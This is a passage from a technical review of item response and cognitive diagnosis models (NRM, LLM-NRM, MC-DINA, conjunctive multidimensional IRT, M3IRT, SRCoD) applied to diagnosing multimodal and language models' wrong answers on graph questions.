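In the NRM, every option k has a slope aₖ and an intercept cₖ. A test-taker of ability θ chooses option k with probability:

> P(k) = exp(aₖθ + cₖ) ÷ Σ exp(aₘθ + cₘ)

The sum runs over all options m, including the correct one. The intercept sets an option's appeal to a test-taker of average ability (θ = 0), and the slope sets how that appeal changes as ability rises.

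An option's slope can be interpreted only relative to the other slopes on the same item. Adding 5 to all of them multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same amount and leaves each probability unchanged, so no amount of data could show which set of slopes is right. The same is true of the intercepts. The usual remedy is to require an item's slopes to add up to zero, and its intercepts too.

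Here are illustrative values for the example item, with the probabilities they give:

| | A (correct) | B | C | D | C's share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 1.0 | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | – |
| Intercept | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.6 | – |
| Ability −1 | 9% | 51% | 19% | 21% | 21% |
| Ability 0 | 29% | 32% | 26% | 13% | 37% |
| Ability 1 | 58% | 13% | 24% | 5% | 56% |

For a test-taker of ability 1, exp(aₖθ + cₖ) is 3.32 for A, 0.74 for B, 1.35 for C and 0.30 for D. These add up to 5.71, so the probability of choosing C is 1.35 ÷ 5.71, or 24%.

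When strong test-takers get the item wrong, they mostly choose C, so the NRM ranks C as the stronger test-takers' error. Overall, strong test-takers don't choose C much more often than weak ones do, because most of them get the item right. The ranking fits both likely causes of C, misreading the starting velocity and forgetting to subtract it, since each is a single mistake in otherwise correct work. The formula therefore can't distinguish between them.

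Options B and D show the problem more clearly because they have the same slope. B is about 2.5 times as popular as D at every level of ability, and a ranking by slope would rank them equally, even though B most likely comes from faulty reasoning and D from misreading. The ability estimate doesn't separate them either, because a test-taker's answers affect it only through the sum of the slopes of the chosen options, and B and D each contribute −0.6.

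### Ranking students' wrong answers

Researchers have mostly used the NRM on physics inventories to find out which wrong answers are better than others. In *Quantitatively ranking incorrect responses to multiple-choice questions using item response theory*, Smith, Louis and colleagues (2019) did this for the Force and Motion Conceptual Evaluation, a 47-question inventory on Newtonian mechanics. Answers from 7,288 students before and after instruction gave them 12,388 usable sets of responses. They state that their ranking assumes students who get most questions right also tend to choose better wrong answers.

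The plain NRM sometimes linked the correct option to low ability on these data. Smith and colleagues therefore used a nested version. A two-parameter model first predicts whether the student answers correctly, and the NRM then divides the wrong answers among the distractors.

In question 19, a toy car moves to the left and speeds up at a steady rate, and the student has to choose the matching graph of force against time. The correct graph, which 27% chose, shows a constant negative force. The highest-ranked wrong answer, which only 3% chose, shows a constant positive force. The most popular wrong answer, which 52% chose, shows a changing force and ranks lower. A student might choose the constant positive force after overlooking the word "left", misreading a line above the axis as one below it, or making a mistake about the sign. The answer's high rank shows that the students who chose it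 did well on the rest of the test, but not which of these mistakes they made.

To decide whether two slopes really differed, Smith and colleagues refitted the model to more than 100,000 random samples of 7,300 response sets. All the samples came from the same data, so this tested how stable the ranking was among these students but not whether it would hold for others.

*Comparing item response theory models for ranking incorrect response options* (Smith, Kazmi and colleagues, 2024) fitted the plain NRM to the earlier data and to 9,875 response sets from another source, without telling the software which options were correct. The correct option had the highest slope on every question in both datasets, but the order of the wrong options differed on most questions. On seven questions, the most popular wrong answer was the best distractor in the second dataset but the worst, or tied for worst,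 in the first. Only six questions, including question 19, had the same best distractor in every analysis.

Smith and colleagues suspect that rarely chosen options made the rankings inconsistent. The slope of such an option depends heavily on how the few students who chose it answered the other questions, and students in the second dataset chose unpopular options more often. But dropping the less common options did not fix the rankings. For 22 questions, it left a consistent order for only the correct answer and one distractor.

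The NRM may be hard to fit reliably to multimodal models. The 2024 analysis suggests about 20 test-takers for every response option. The TUG-K has 130 options, so it would need about 2,600, and the largest TUG-K study so far tested 15 models. Models also almost never choose many of the distractors, and the students' rankings became unreliable when distractors were rarely chosen.

With only 15 multimodal models as test-takers, a plot is safer than fitted curves. In *Diagnostic Opportunities Using Rasch Measurement*, Wind and Gale (2015) estimated the ability of 403 eighth-grade students from their right and wrong answers, then plotted how often students at each ability level chose each option. The same plot for the models would be rough, but readers could see how few data points each curve was based on.

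### An NRM for language models

A language model can provide more data per item than a student can. Before it writes an answer, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), including the option letters. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the option letters' probabilities as the response. If a model gives A 60% and C 30%, the analysis keeps both numbers instead of only the letter A.

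Fei and colleagues fitted their model, LLM-NRM, to 189 language models and 31,554 multiple-choice items from 14 text benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and common sense. The language models ranged from 70 million to 235 billion parameters, and the oldest dated from 2019. As far as the researchers know, this was the first use of the NRM on language models.

LLM-NRM adds three things to Bock's formula, each for a habit that could otherwise distort the ability estimates. The first two change the appeal of option k:

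> uₖ = s × (aₖθ + cₖ + δₖ)

Here s is the sharpness of a particular language model, meaning how concentrated its choices are on the options it is most likely to pick. On the example item, at ability 0 and with no position preference, increasing s from 1 to 2 would raise the probability of B from 32% to 38% and cut that of D from 13% to 6%, but the options' ranking by probability would stay the same. The second term, δₖ, is the model's preference for the position in which option k appears, regardless of the option's content.

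The third addition is for guessing on items that are too hard:

> P(k) = exp[(1 − G)uₖ + Gρₖ] ÷ Σ exp[(1 − G)uₘ + Gρₘ]

G lies between 0 and 1 and rises as the item's difficulty exceeds the model's ability. As G rises, the choice depends less on the content of the options and more on the fallback pattern ρ, which describes the positions the model favors when an item is too hard for it. When s is 1 and the other additions are zero, the formula reduces to Bock's.

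The additions in LLM-NRM seem to improve the ability estimates. Fei and colleagues compared their estimates for 48 language models with the Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by human preference. The rank correlation was 0.92 for LLM-NRM, 0.87 for simple accuracy and 0.83 for the plain NRM fitted to each model's chosen options. So recording the distractors reduced agreement with the leaderboard unless the analysis also allowed for the models' habits.

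LLM-NRM estimates position preferences from the answers instead of removing them by shuffling the options. This is reasonable with 31,554 items, which are enough to make a preference for the letter C obvious. On a 26-item inventory, such a preference would be easy to confuse with the appeal of the content that happens to be in third place, so shuffling is still the better choice.

### Information about ability is not information about the cause

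Knowing which distractor a language model chose, rather than only whether it was right, increased Fisher information by an average of 101%. Fisher information measures how much an item helps to estimate ability, and it increased on all 14 benchmarks.

For Bock's model, the extra information has a simple form:

> Extra information = P(wrong) × variance of the slopes among the wrong answers

On the example item at ability 0, a right-or-wrong score provides 0.35 units of information about ability, and the choice of distractor adds 0.11, or 30%. All of the added information comes from distinguishing C from B and D. Whether a wrong answer was B or D adds no information about ability because their slopes are equal, but it is the most useful thing to know about this item for separating misreading from faulty reasoning.

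Fei and colleagues also estimated ability from wrong answers alone. They fitted the item parameters to some of the language models, then estimated the ability of the remaining models using only the distractors those models had chosen. These estimates had a rank correlation of 0.94 with those from the full responses. Right-or-wrong scores alone reached 0.98, so they are still the better guide to the ranking. Both correlations are with LLM-NRM's own estimates, not with an independent measure of ability.

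LLM-NRM also produced useful item parameters from only five language models and came close to its full performance with about 40, which would help with multimodal models because there are few of them. However, the test measured how well those parameters predicted correct answers, so it does not show that five models are enough to estimate the slope of each distractor.

LLM-NRM is of limited use on graph questions because it has a single ability, so it can't represent a language model that reasons well but reads poorly. Its three additions don't solve this problem. The fallback pattern, for example, depends only on the position of the options, so it can't capture a multimodal model that always reads the start of a line as zero and therefore chooses C wherever it appears among the options.

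It also takes the option probabilities from the first token of the answer, with written reasoning switched off, so the model must choose a letter before it can write out any working, such as a slope calculation. Turning on reasoning changed which items GPT-5.2 failed on the relativity inventory, so a diagnosis from first-token probabilities might not apply to the model as people use it. An alternative is to run each item repeatedly with reasoning on and use the share of runs in which the model chose each option in place of the first-token probabilities. The 40 runs described earlier would give 25% for A, 5% for B, 70% for C and 0% for D.

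Finally, all 14 benchmarks consist of text, so the results say nothing about how distractors behave when a model can misread a figure.

### Linking each option to skills

Cognitive diagnosis models drop the single ability and ask which of several skills a test-taker has. The best known is DINA, short for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate". The analyst lists the skills that each item requires. A test-taker who has all of them answers correctly unless they slip, and anyone who lacks even one can only guess:

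> P(correct) = 1 − s with every required skill, and g without

Here s is the chance of a slip on that item (not the sharpness, as in LLM-NRM), and g is the chance of a lucky guess. *Mechanics Cognitive Diagnostic* (2026) describes an introductory physics test that uses DINA to report which learning objectives a student has mastered. *The Force Concept Inventory Across Continents* (2026) uses G-DINA, a more flexible version in which having only some of the required skills can also raise the chance of success.

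Suppose the example item requires two skills, "reads the graph" and "infers the slope". There are four possible combinations:

| Reads the graph | Infers the slope | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A |
| Yes | No | B |
| No | Yes | D |
| No | No | Any option, at random |

With right-or-wrong scoring, DINA can separate the first row from the other three but cannot tell those three apart. If every item on a test requires both skills, adding items won't help.

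The multiple-choice DINA model (MC-DINA), which de la Torre introduced in *A cognitive diagnosis model for cognitively based multiple-choice options* (2009), uses the last column. The analyst codes an option with the skills of the test-takers it should attract. Here the analyst codes A with both skills, B with only reading and D with only inference. Apart from noise, a single item can then sort test-takers into four groups instead of two.

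*Plausible and Proper Multiple-Choice Items for Diagnostic Classification* (Chiu, Köhn and Wang, 2026) explains that de la Torre originally required the distractors' skill lists to be nested, each contained in the next. That rule would have ruled out this coding, because neither "only reading" nor "only inference" contains the other. Later versions, including the one in the widely used GDINA software, dropped the requirement.

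Dropping it can produce faulty items, so Chiu and colleagues propose two checks. The first is for redundant distractors, and an item fails if any distractor's skill list contains the correct answer's whole list. The second is for test-takers who would be equally drawn to two distractors. To pass it, the combined skills of each pair of distractors must either include every skill the correct answer requires or match the list of another distractor. B and D pass both checks because neither has both skills and together they have exactly the skills that A requires.

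### Where option C fits

Option C has no obvious code in this scheme. Test-takers who infer slopes well but misread the starting velocity will choose it, which suggests giving it the same code as D. So will those who read the graph but forget to subtract, which suggests the code for B. MC-DINA allows neither, because each coded option needs a different list of skills.

The analyst could leave C uncoded, as one would with an option like "none of the above", but choosing C would then count as evidence of having neither skill. Under MC-DINA, people with neither skill choose at random, while everyone else mostly chooses the option that matches their skills. Suppose the matching option attracts 85% of people in the latter groups and each other option attracts 5%. C then attracts 25% of people with neither skill but only 5% of each other group. If the four groups are equally common, a test-taker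 who chooses C has a 62.5% chance of having neither skill. Choosing such an option on two items raises the chance to 89%. A multimodal model that reasons perfectly but keeps misreading where lines start would therefore be confidently misdiagnosed as having neither skill.

Splitting the skills more finely makes the ambiguity easier to see but doesn't remove it. If "reads the start of the line" and "subtracts the starting value" are separate skills, C still attracts both people who lack only the first and people who lack only the second.

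A more general form of the model handles C better. In this form, described on RDocumentation, a website with manuals for the R programming language, every group has its own probability of choosing every option, and the analyst estimates these probabilities from the data. If C turns out to be about as common among test-takers who misread as among those who reason badly, choosing it will barely change a test-taker's classification, as it should. The information for classifying that test-taker has to come from other options. If every distractor on a test were like C, the two groups would give the same answers and the data could not distinguish them.

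With only two skills, an item can also have at most two coded distractors, because the correct answer uses the code "both", which leaves only "reading" and "inference". TUG-K items have four distractors. In the redesigned version of the example item, 1.3 m/s² came from faulty reasoning and 2.0 m/s² mostly from misreading the start. Those two distractors could be given the two codes, but B and D would then be uncoded.

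### Fitting the model to few test-takers

MC-DINA is also hard to fit with few test-takers. Chiu and colleagues simulated tests with 30 items, five skills and five options per item. When the items were well designed, the fitting algorithm reached a solution in 1% to 3% of simulations with 20 test-takers and in at least 98% with 100.

A simpler method, which compares each test-taker's answers with the ideal answers for every combination of skills and picks the closest match, did much better. With 20 simulated test-takers, it classified all five skills correctly about 85% of the time. It is also more promising here because it estimates nothing from the group, so it could classify even a single multimodal model. However, the simulated test-takers followed the analyst's coding, and a real model might not.

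Mistakes in the coding can greatly reduce accuracy. Chiu and colleagues' second simulation included only test-takers whose skills fitted two distractors equally well on the ambiguous items. This is the reverse of the problem with C, where one option fits two kinds of test-taker. With 20 test-takers, the simpler method classified 96% correctly when all ten items were sound and 12% when all ten were ambiguous.

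### What researchers have tried on AI models

Several teams have applied cognitive diagnosis to language models, but with right-or-wrong scoring. Liu, Xu and Gu (*Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, 2026) fitted DINA to 2,765 language models on 903 hard mathematics problems, with 28 skills. Arda, Zheng and colleagues (*SkillEval*, 2026) used a neural-network relative of DINA on 3,811 language models and 100 skills. The skill profiles hardly changed when they retrained the network, with an average correlation of 0.96 between runs. They credit this to fixing in advance which skills each item requires. Reproducible profiles can still be wrong if items are assigned the wrong skills. Three annotators checked a sample of the assignments and accepted 84%.

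Both studies had thousands of test-takers, but *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a way to diagnose a single test-taker. One test-taker's answers aren't enough to estimate how often slips and guesses occur on each item, so the method sets both probabilities to 10%. The diagnosis depends on that choice, so anyone who uses the method should try other values.

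No published study seems to fit either the NRM or MC-DINA to the distractors that multimodal models choose. The item response models for multimodal benchmarks, including the one by Uebayashi and colleagues, predict only whether the answer is right.

The closest study comes from the College Board, which runs the SAT. *Multimodal Item Parameter Estimation using Simulated Response Probabilities* (Ormerod and Kim, 2026) trained a multimodal model to predict how often students at 20 levels of ability would choose each option. It used 13.9 million student responses to 4,848 mathematics items, in which both questions and options could contain images. On new items, the difficulties derived from the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones. These predictions may be useful to test developers, but they don't show whether the model itself could read the figures, because it was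 imitating students and its prompt included the correct answer.

Asking a separate question for each skill avoids the problem with C. *ChartProbe* (2026) uses the code that draws each chart to generate separate questions on perception, grounding (matching words to parts of the chart) and simple reasoning. For the example item, one question would ask for the starting velocity and another for the slope. A model that answers 0 m/s to the first has misread the graph, and no one needs to infer that from its choice of distractor.

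## Giving perception and reasoning separate parameters

Multidimensional IRT gives each test-taker several abilities instead of a single one, so perception and reasoning can each have their own parameter. The researcher then has to decide how these abilities combine. In a compensatory model, a high ability can make up for a low one, while in a conjunctive (or noncompensatory) model, success requires both.

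### Adding or multiplying

With a perception ability θₚ and a reasoning ability θᵣ, the usual compensatory formula is:

> P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp[−(aₚθₚ + aᵣθᵣ − d)])

Here aₚ and aᵣ are the item's discriminations for the two abilities, and d sets its overall difficulty. The formula adds the abilities together before converting the sum into a probability.

The conjunctive formula multiplies two probabilities instead:

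> P = [1 ÷ (1 + exp[−(θₚ − bₚ)])] × [1 ÷ (1 + exp[−(θᵣ − bᵣ)])]

The left factor is the chance of reading the graph correctly, and the right factor is the chance of reasoning correctly from a correct reading. Each factor is a Rasch model with its own difficulty. This is the multicomponent latent trait model, which Susan Embretson published in 1980 under the name Susan Whitely.

Suppose a test-taker has a perception ability of −3 and a reasoning ability of 3, every difficulty is 0 and every discrimination is 1. In the compensatory model the abilities cancel, and the chance of success is 50%. In the conjunctive model it is 4.7% × 95.3%, or 4.5%.

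Embretson and Yang (2006), in *Multicomponent Latent Trait Models for Complex Tasks*, argue that the compensatory formula is wrong for tasks with successive stages, because a later stage needs correct information from an earlier one. This describes most graph questions well. In the example item, a multimodal model can't use its knowledge of physics to work out that the line starts at 2 m/s. The conjunctive formula is therefore a much better starting point, although a strong reasoner can sometimes make up for a misreading, for instance by noticing that its result is not among the options and looking at the graph again.

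### Why the choice of formula matters

The wrong formula is least accurate for the test-takers a diagnosis is meant to identify. *Misspecifying Non-Compensatory as Compensatory IRT* (Tamano, Hino and Mochihashi, 2025) reviews simulations in which both formulas fitted conjunctive data almost equally well on average, but the compensatory formula badly underestimated the stronger skill of people who were strong in one skill and weak in the other.

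They attribute this to adding the skills together, which overestimates such people's chance of success. When these people get fewer answers right than predicted, the fit lowers their estimated skills, especially the stronger one. A multimodal model that reasons well but misreads graphs would therefore look like a mediocre reasoner.

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the formulas on language models' answers to 1,040 text-only planning problems. Each formula was scored by its prediction loss on answers it had not been fitted to, with lower being better. The loss was 0.357 with one ability, 0.353 with two compensatory abilities and 0.325 with two conjunctive abilities. Adding a second ability therefore barely improved prediction under the compensatory formula but improved it modestly under the conjunctive one.

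They also report that the conjunctive model has the best BIC, a score that penalizes extra parameters. But their figures imply that they calculated the penalty with a sample size of nine. With ten or more, the single-ability model would have the best BIC, so the predictions are the better evidence. The two abilities were both kinds of planning, not perception and reasoning.

Conjunctive models are hard to fit because they need a separate difficulty for each stage of each item, but a final answer alone doesn't show which stage went wrong. When Stewart and colleagues tried one on the Force Concept Inventory, the software did not reach a solution.

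Testing each stage separately helps estimate its parameters. In Embretson's original study, people first solved verbal analogies in the usual way. Later they saw each analogy without its answer options and stated the rule behind it. Finally, they received the correct rule and picked the answer. This last task gives people the correct result of the first stage, just as a written description of a graph gives a model the correct reading.

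In a simulation with 2,000 test-takers and 15 items, Embretson and Yang's ability estimates correlated with the true abilities at about 0.82 when based on the final answers alone, 0.91 when based on the separate tasks, and 0.93 when based on both. Their later paper, *A Multicomponent Latent Trait Model for Diagnosis*, extended the approach to broader tests, such as achievement tests, in which different items involve different stages.

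### Two multimodal models with the same score

With only a handful of multimodal models, a researcher can skip the fitting and work with percentages. Suppose model X reads graphs correctly 90% of the time and reasons correctly 50% of the time, while model Y does the reverse:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the graph correctly | 90% | 50% |
| Reasons correctly from a correct reading | 50% | 90% |
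| Score with the graph | 45% | 45% |
| Score with a description in its place | 50% | 90% |
| Score with the graph ÷ score with the description | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Suppose one model reads a graph correctly 90% of the time and reasons correctly 50% of the time, and a second model has these rates reversed. The conjunctive formula multiplies the two rates, so both models score 45% with the graph, and that score alone can't distinguish them. A text description of the graph removes the need to read it, so the score with the description is the rate of correct reasoning. Dividing the score with the graph by the score with the description gives the rate of correct reading.

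If A is the score with the graph, B the score with the description and n the number of items in each form, the standard error of the ratio is approximately:

> SE = (A ÷ B) × √[(1 − A) ÷ (nA) + (1 − B) ÷ (nB)]

With 100 items in one form and 100 different items in the other, the standard error is 0.13 for X and 0.06 for Y. X's reading rate could be anywhere from about 0.64 to perfect. The 0.40 gap between X and Y is still almost three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. With only 26 items per form, the length of the TUG-K, the standard errors would be 0.26 and 0.11, and the same gap could easily be chance.

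Using the same items in both forms gives a more precise estimate of the reading rate. This is awkward with students, who would remember the description when they saw the graph, but a multimodal model can start each item in a new conversation. Suppose X reasons the same way about an item in either form, and solves 50 of 100 items from the description and 45 of those 50 from the graph. The estimated reading rate is still 0.90, but its standard error falls from 0.13 to about 0.04. For Y, which solves 90 items from the description and 45 of those from the graph, the standard error falls only slightly, to 0.05.

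These rates also show what usually causes each model's wrong answers. Out of 100 items, X reads the graph correctly but reasons badly on 45, misreads it but reasons well on five, and does both badly on five. For Y, the first two counts are reversed. Among wrong answers with only one fault, 10% of X's and 90% of Y's are therefore perception failures.

A researcher can use these percentages as priors in Bayes' rule. With the illustrative probabilities given earlier for option C, the chance that a choice of C reflects a perception failure is 12% for X and 92% for Y. Nearly all of that difference comes from the priors.

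### When the description changes the task

The division works only if the description is complete and leaves the reasoning as hard as it was with the graph. If an awkward description lowers X's score from 50% to 45%, X's estimated reading rate rises to 1.00. If the description includes some of the reasoning and X scores 60%, the estimate falls to 0.75. A ratio well above 1 is a warning sign, because a true reading rate can't exceed 1.

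Some figures can't be put into words without changing the task. *VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026), a benchmark of visual puzzles, used descriptions that were meant to contain everything visible without revealing the rule. It excluded puzzles about rotation and three-dimensional shapes because text would lose too much of the spatial structure or give away the answer. Of the 395 photo-like puzzles in the other three categories, it kept 209. Straight-line graphs are easier to describe than most of these puzzles, but a curve may need a list of points.

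Switching from images to text does not seem to lower accuracy much in itself. Yang and colleagues had four models answer questions from an image and then from their own description of it, which they wrote before seeing the question. Average accuracy fell by 0.1 to 3.4 points, depending on the model. However, this result does not show whether a researcher's description of a particular graph is complete.

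### When reading and reasoning are related

The division also assumes that success at reading and success at reasoning are independent across items. If graphs that are easy to read also tend to be easy to reason about, the estimated reading rate will be too high.

Wu and colleagues measured reading directly, so their results can test whether reading and reasoning are independent. After reinforcement learning, a small model read 22.6% of their network-coloring puzzles correctly. When given the true reading, it solved 31.0%. If the two stages were independent, it would have solved about 7% of the puzzles from the image, but it solved 18.8%. Dividing 18.8 by 31.0 gives an estimated reading rate of 61%, nearly three times the measured rate.

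A likely reason is that networks with few connections are easy both to read and to color. A reading also counted as correct only if it matched the true network exactly, so some readings marked wrong may have contained only harmless errors.

Even without independence, if the other assumptions hold, the ratio is the share of graphs that a multimodal model reads correctly among the items it can reason through. This is useful to a developer because better reading alone would raise the score on those items, but it isn't an overall reading rate. A researcher can get closer to the overall rate by grouping items of similar difficulty and computing the ratio within each group, though this leaves few items in each.

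### Correcting for guesses

A multimodal model may also choose the right option after a misreading or bad reasoning. Embretson and Yang call the chance of this g. If g is the same in both forms, the correction is:

> Reading rate = (A − g) ÷ (B − g)

Suppose X and Y guess at random among four options whenever they fail at either stage, so g is 0.25. Both now score 58.75% with the graph. With the description, X scores 62.5% and Y scores 92.5%. Dividing the graph score by the description score would give reading rates of 0.94 for X and 0.64 for Y, which overstates Y's reading ability. Correcting for guessing restores the rates to 0.90 and 0.50, but makes the estimates less precise. With 100 separate items per form, the standard error for X rises from 0.13 to 0.18.

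Setting g to one divided by the number of options is risky because a misreading often leads to a matching distractor instead of a random guess. If X and Y never guessed and a researcher still used 0.25, their estimated reading rates would be 0.80 and 0.31. The text-only form roughly shows how often a model succeeds without the graph, but a model that sees no graph may behave differently from one that misreads it. Reporting the result for several values of g is safer.

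One might hope to find g by checking how often a multimodal model answers correctly after describing the figure wrongly. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues had five models describe each of the 209 puzzles and then solve it. GPT-5.2 judged the descriptions against verified ones and agreed with human judges on 93% of them. The last column here follows from their published percentages:

| Multimodal model | Correct descriptions | Right answers after a correct description | Right answers after a faulty description |
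|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 (7B) | 12% | 52% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62% | 69% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 91% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 86% | 91% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85% | 88% | 88% |

The three older models usually answered incorrectly when their description was faulty. Faulty descriptions made practically no difference to Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which still answered correctly nine times out of ten. Guessing can hardly explain that rate. More likely, the mistakes were about details that didn't matter, or the models had picked up visual information that they left out of their descriptions.

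The share of correct descriptions is therefore a poor substitute for a recent model's reading rate. For Claude Opus 5, multiplying 86% by 91% predicts a score of 78%, but it scored 91%. The division method avoids this problem because it uses only the answers, which is a good reason to prefer it when a complete description is possible.

### M3IRT

Uebayashi and colleagues divide ability according to what a multimodal model receives, instead of what it does with it. Their method, M3IRT (multimodal and multidimensional item response theory), appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. Each multimodal model has four abilities, and the input form determines which of them count:

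> Ability = base + I × image + T × text + I × T × cross-modal

Every multimodal model answers every item in four forms: with both the image and the question text, with only the image, with only the text, and with neither. I is 1 if the form includes the image and 0 if not, and T is defined the same way for the question text. The base ability always counts, and the cross-modal ability counts only when the model receives both the image and the text.

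The method splits each item's difficulty and discrimination into the same four parts. A simpler version, M2IRT, puts the totals into the standard two-parameter formula. M3IRT first multiplies each ability by the item's discrimination for that ability, so an item can depend heavily on one ability and hardly at all on another.

The main purpose was to find the best questions in a benchmark. Uebayashi and colleagues collected answers from 24 models on MMMU, a benchmark of undergraduate-level questions, and on MathVista, and from 23 models on SEED-Bench, a general test of image understanding. They added bad questions, made by swapping images or text between items, and had each method pick a tenth of the pool. They then compared the models' ranking on this small set with their ranking on the original benchmark. The rank correlations were:

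| Benchmark | M3IRT | M2IRT | IRT with one ability | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| MathVista | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| SEED-Bench | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

M3IRT also avoided most of the bad questions, which made up 5% to 14% of its selections, compared with 27% to 32% for IRT with one ability. They made up 29% to 34% of random selections, which is odd if half the pool was bad, as reported. On MathVista, random selection ranked the models almost as well as M3IRT. On a fourth dataset, made up of yes-or-no questions, both new methods ranked the models less accurately than the alternatives did. M3IRT is still a promising way to weed out questions that don't need the figure.

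### Why the image ability is not a reading rate

M3IRT's image ability reflects how much better a multimodal model does when it has the image, so it doesn't isolate skill at reading figures. On the example item, a model could find the slope even in the figure-only form, and this success would raise its image ability although it had to reason as well as read. When an item can't be solved without the question text, correct reading contributes to the cross-modal ability instead, again mixed with reasoning.

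Suppose models X and Y, which both score 45% with the figure and text, get the same items right in that form and fail every item in the other three forms. Their data are then identical, so M3IRT has to give them identical abilities. The data can't show that X reads well and Y reasons well, because none of the four forms supplies a correct reading.

M3IRT also adds its abilities together, as a compensatory model does. On MathVista, Amazon's Nova Lite has a text ability of 4.0 and no image or cross-modal ability, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B has a cross-modal ability of 4.0 and no image or text ability. Both totals are 4.1. Adding makes sense for measuring how much each input helps, but not for a task that a model should fail if it can't read the graph. The abilities also can't be negative, so an image can't lower a model's total ability, even if the model misreads the image and would have done better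 by guessing.

The published profiles also need careful handling because many of the estimates sit at a limit, so the data probably don't determine them well. On SEED-Bench, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-VL-72B all have image and text abilities of 2.0, apparently the upper limit, and a cross-modal ability of zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a cross-modal ability of zero on MMMU but 3.1 on MathVista. M3IRT may still select good questions, but these numbers are weak evidence about what a particular model can do.

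### SRCoD

M3IRT learns about items only from the answers of a pool of multimodal models. If most of the pool can't read a certain kind of chart, the chart will seem to contribute little to the answer. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, October 2026) introduces SRCoD (structure-response co-calibrated diagnosis), which is meant to reduce this problem by also analyzing each item's content.

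SRCoD first estimates whether the information about an item's correct answer is in both the image and the text, in only one of them, or only in their combination. It uses this estimate as an anchor for the item's difficulty and discrimination in a model much like M3IRT, giving clear estimates more weight than ambiguous ones. It then fits the model to the answers of 14 multimodal models in the four input forms, so an item's fitted difficulty and discrimination can differ from the anchor.

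SRCoD then labels each item. Suppose it predicts that an average multimodal model would get the example item right 25% of the time from the options alone, 25% with the text, 60% with the figure and 70% with both. The figure alone adds 35 points, the text alone adds none, and both together add only ten more than the figure alone, so SRCoD would label the item visual-dominant. The other labels are textual-dominant, redundant (either input is enough) and synergistic (the item needs both).

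To check the labels, Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 items from each of three benchmarks and showed them to people with either the figure or the question text missing. An input counted as sufficient if at least three of five people answered correctly. This is how often each method agreed with the resulting labels:

| Method | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| SRCoD | 61% |
| M3IRT | 56% |
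| Direct comparison of accuracy across forms | 42% |
| Item content alone | 35% |
| Random label | 25% |

SRCoD's lead over M3IRT is small but unlikely to be due to chance, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.0 to 6.9 points. However, SRCoD disagrees with the human labels on almost 40% of items. Errors in the labels may explain some of this disagreement. If five people guessed on a four-option item, at least three would be right about 10% of the time, and agreement between the annotators was only moderate. The items that are demanding for people also differ from those that are demanding for multimodal models, which would lower the agreement even for a perfect method.

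The labels still depend on the pool of models used for fitting. When Zhang and colleagues fitted the methods to only four or six models, SRCoD's agreement held up better than M3IRT's. The labels also predicted broad patterns in the answers of model families left out of the fitting. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if the models in the pool understand molecular diagrams poorly, an item can seem to need the image and text together more than it does. If they have difficulty reading contingency tables, the image can seem less important than it is. For graph questions, the label could therefore attribute a perception failure shared by the whole pool to the item itself.

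Even a perfect label of what an item requires would not explain why a given answer was wrong. If X and Y both choose C on the example item, M3IRT and SRCoD would describe the item the same way for both, although X most likely forgot to subtract the starting velocity and Y most likely misread it. Neither method uses a form with a written description, the only form on which X and Y get different scores.

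## Where norms from human test-takers fail

Norming uses the answers of a reference population, usually students, to set a test's scale and estimate its item properties. A teacher can then compare one student with others and treat a wrong answer as a sign of the difficulty it usually reflects. Both uses rely on assumptions that are reasonable for students but often fail for multimodal models. New data can correct some of these failures but not all.

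### A sample from a population

The students in a norming study represent a larger population of similar students, and each one adds new evidence. Classmates are somewhat alike because they share a teacher, but researchers can sample many classes.

Models have no population comparable to that of human test-takers. A study uses whichever models are available at the time, and many of them share training data or were built from one another. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1,348 language models from a public leaderboard in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, including several retrained versions of the same Llama and Mistral models. Models from different developers are also similar. Säuberli and colleagues measured the probability that 18 text models gave the correct answer on each item, and found that the models were much more like one another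 than like students.

This similarity reduces how much a pool of models can reveal about an item's difficulty. If r is the average correlation between two models' results that comes from shared data or ancestry, N models are worth only this many independent ones:

> Effective number = N ÷ [1 + (N − 1)r]

If r is 0.3, for example, 15 models are worth 2.9 independent ones, and 1,348 are worth 3.3. Adding models of the same kind can never raise the equivalent number of independent models above 1/r. Repeated runs of one model are an extreme case. If r is 0.9, thirty runs are worth 1.1 independent test-takers.

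This shows up in the data when related models miss the same items more often than their abilities predict. A researcher can keep one model per family, or repeat the fit with each family left out in turn. If an item's difficulty changes a lot when one family is missing, the estimate reflects the pool of models more than the item. Neither step makes the pool a sample from a population, so a claim that a model beats 80% of others still depends on which models were included.

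### Items linked by more than ability

Students' responses violate local independence in fairly predictable places, such as items that share a description, and a developer can usually find the link by reading the test, but with models the link may be hidden. On one of their proof-writing tasks, Arkoudas and Batzoglou noticed that a model with the right trick for one problem tended to solve others of the same type, so they fitted separate IRT models to different types of problem.

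Luo and colleagues used a more general remedy, the latent space item response model (LSIRM). It adds a distance to the Rasch model:

> log[P ÷ (1 − P)] = θ + β − distance(z, w)

Here θ is the test-taker's overall ability and β is the item's easiness. The software also gives the test-taker a position z and the item a position w on a two-dimensional map. A correct answer is more likely when z and w are closer together, so two test-takers of equal ability can be likely to get different items right.

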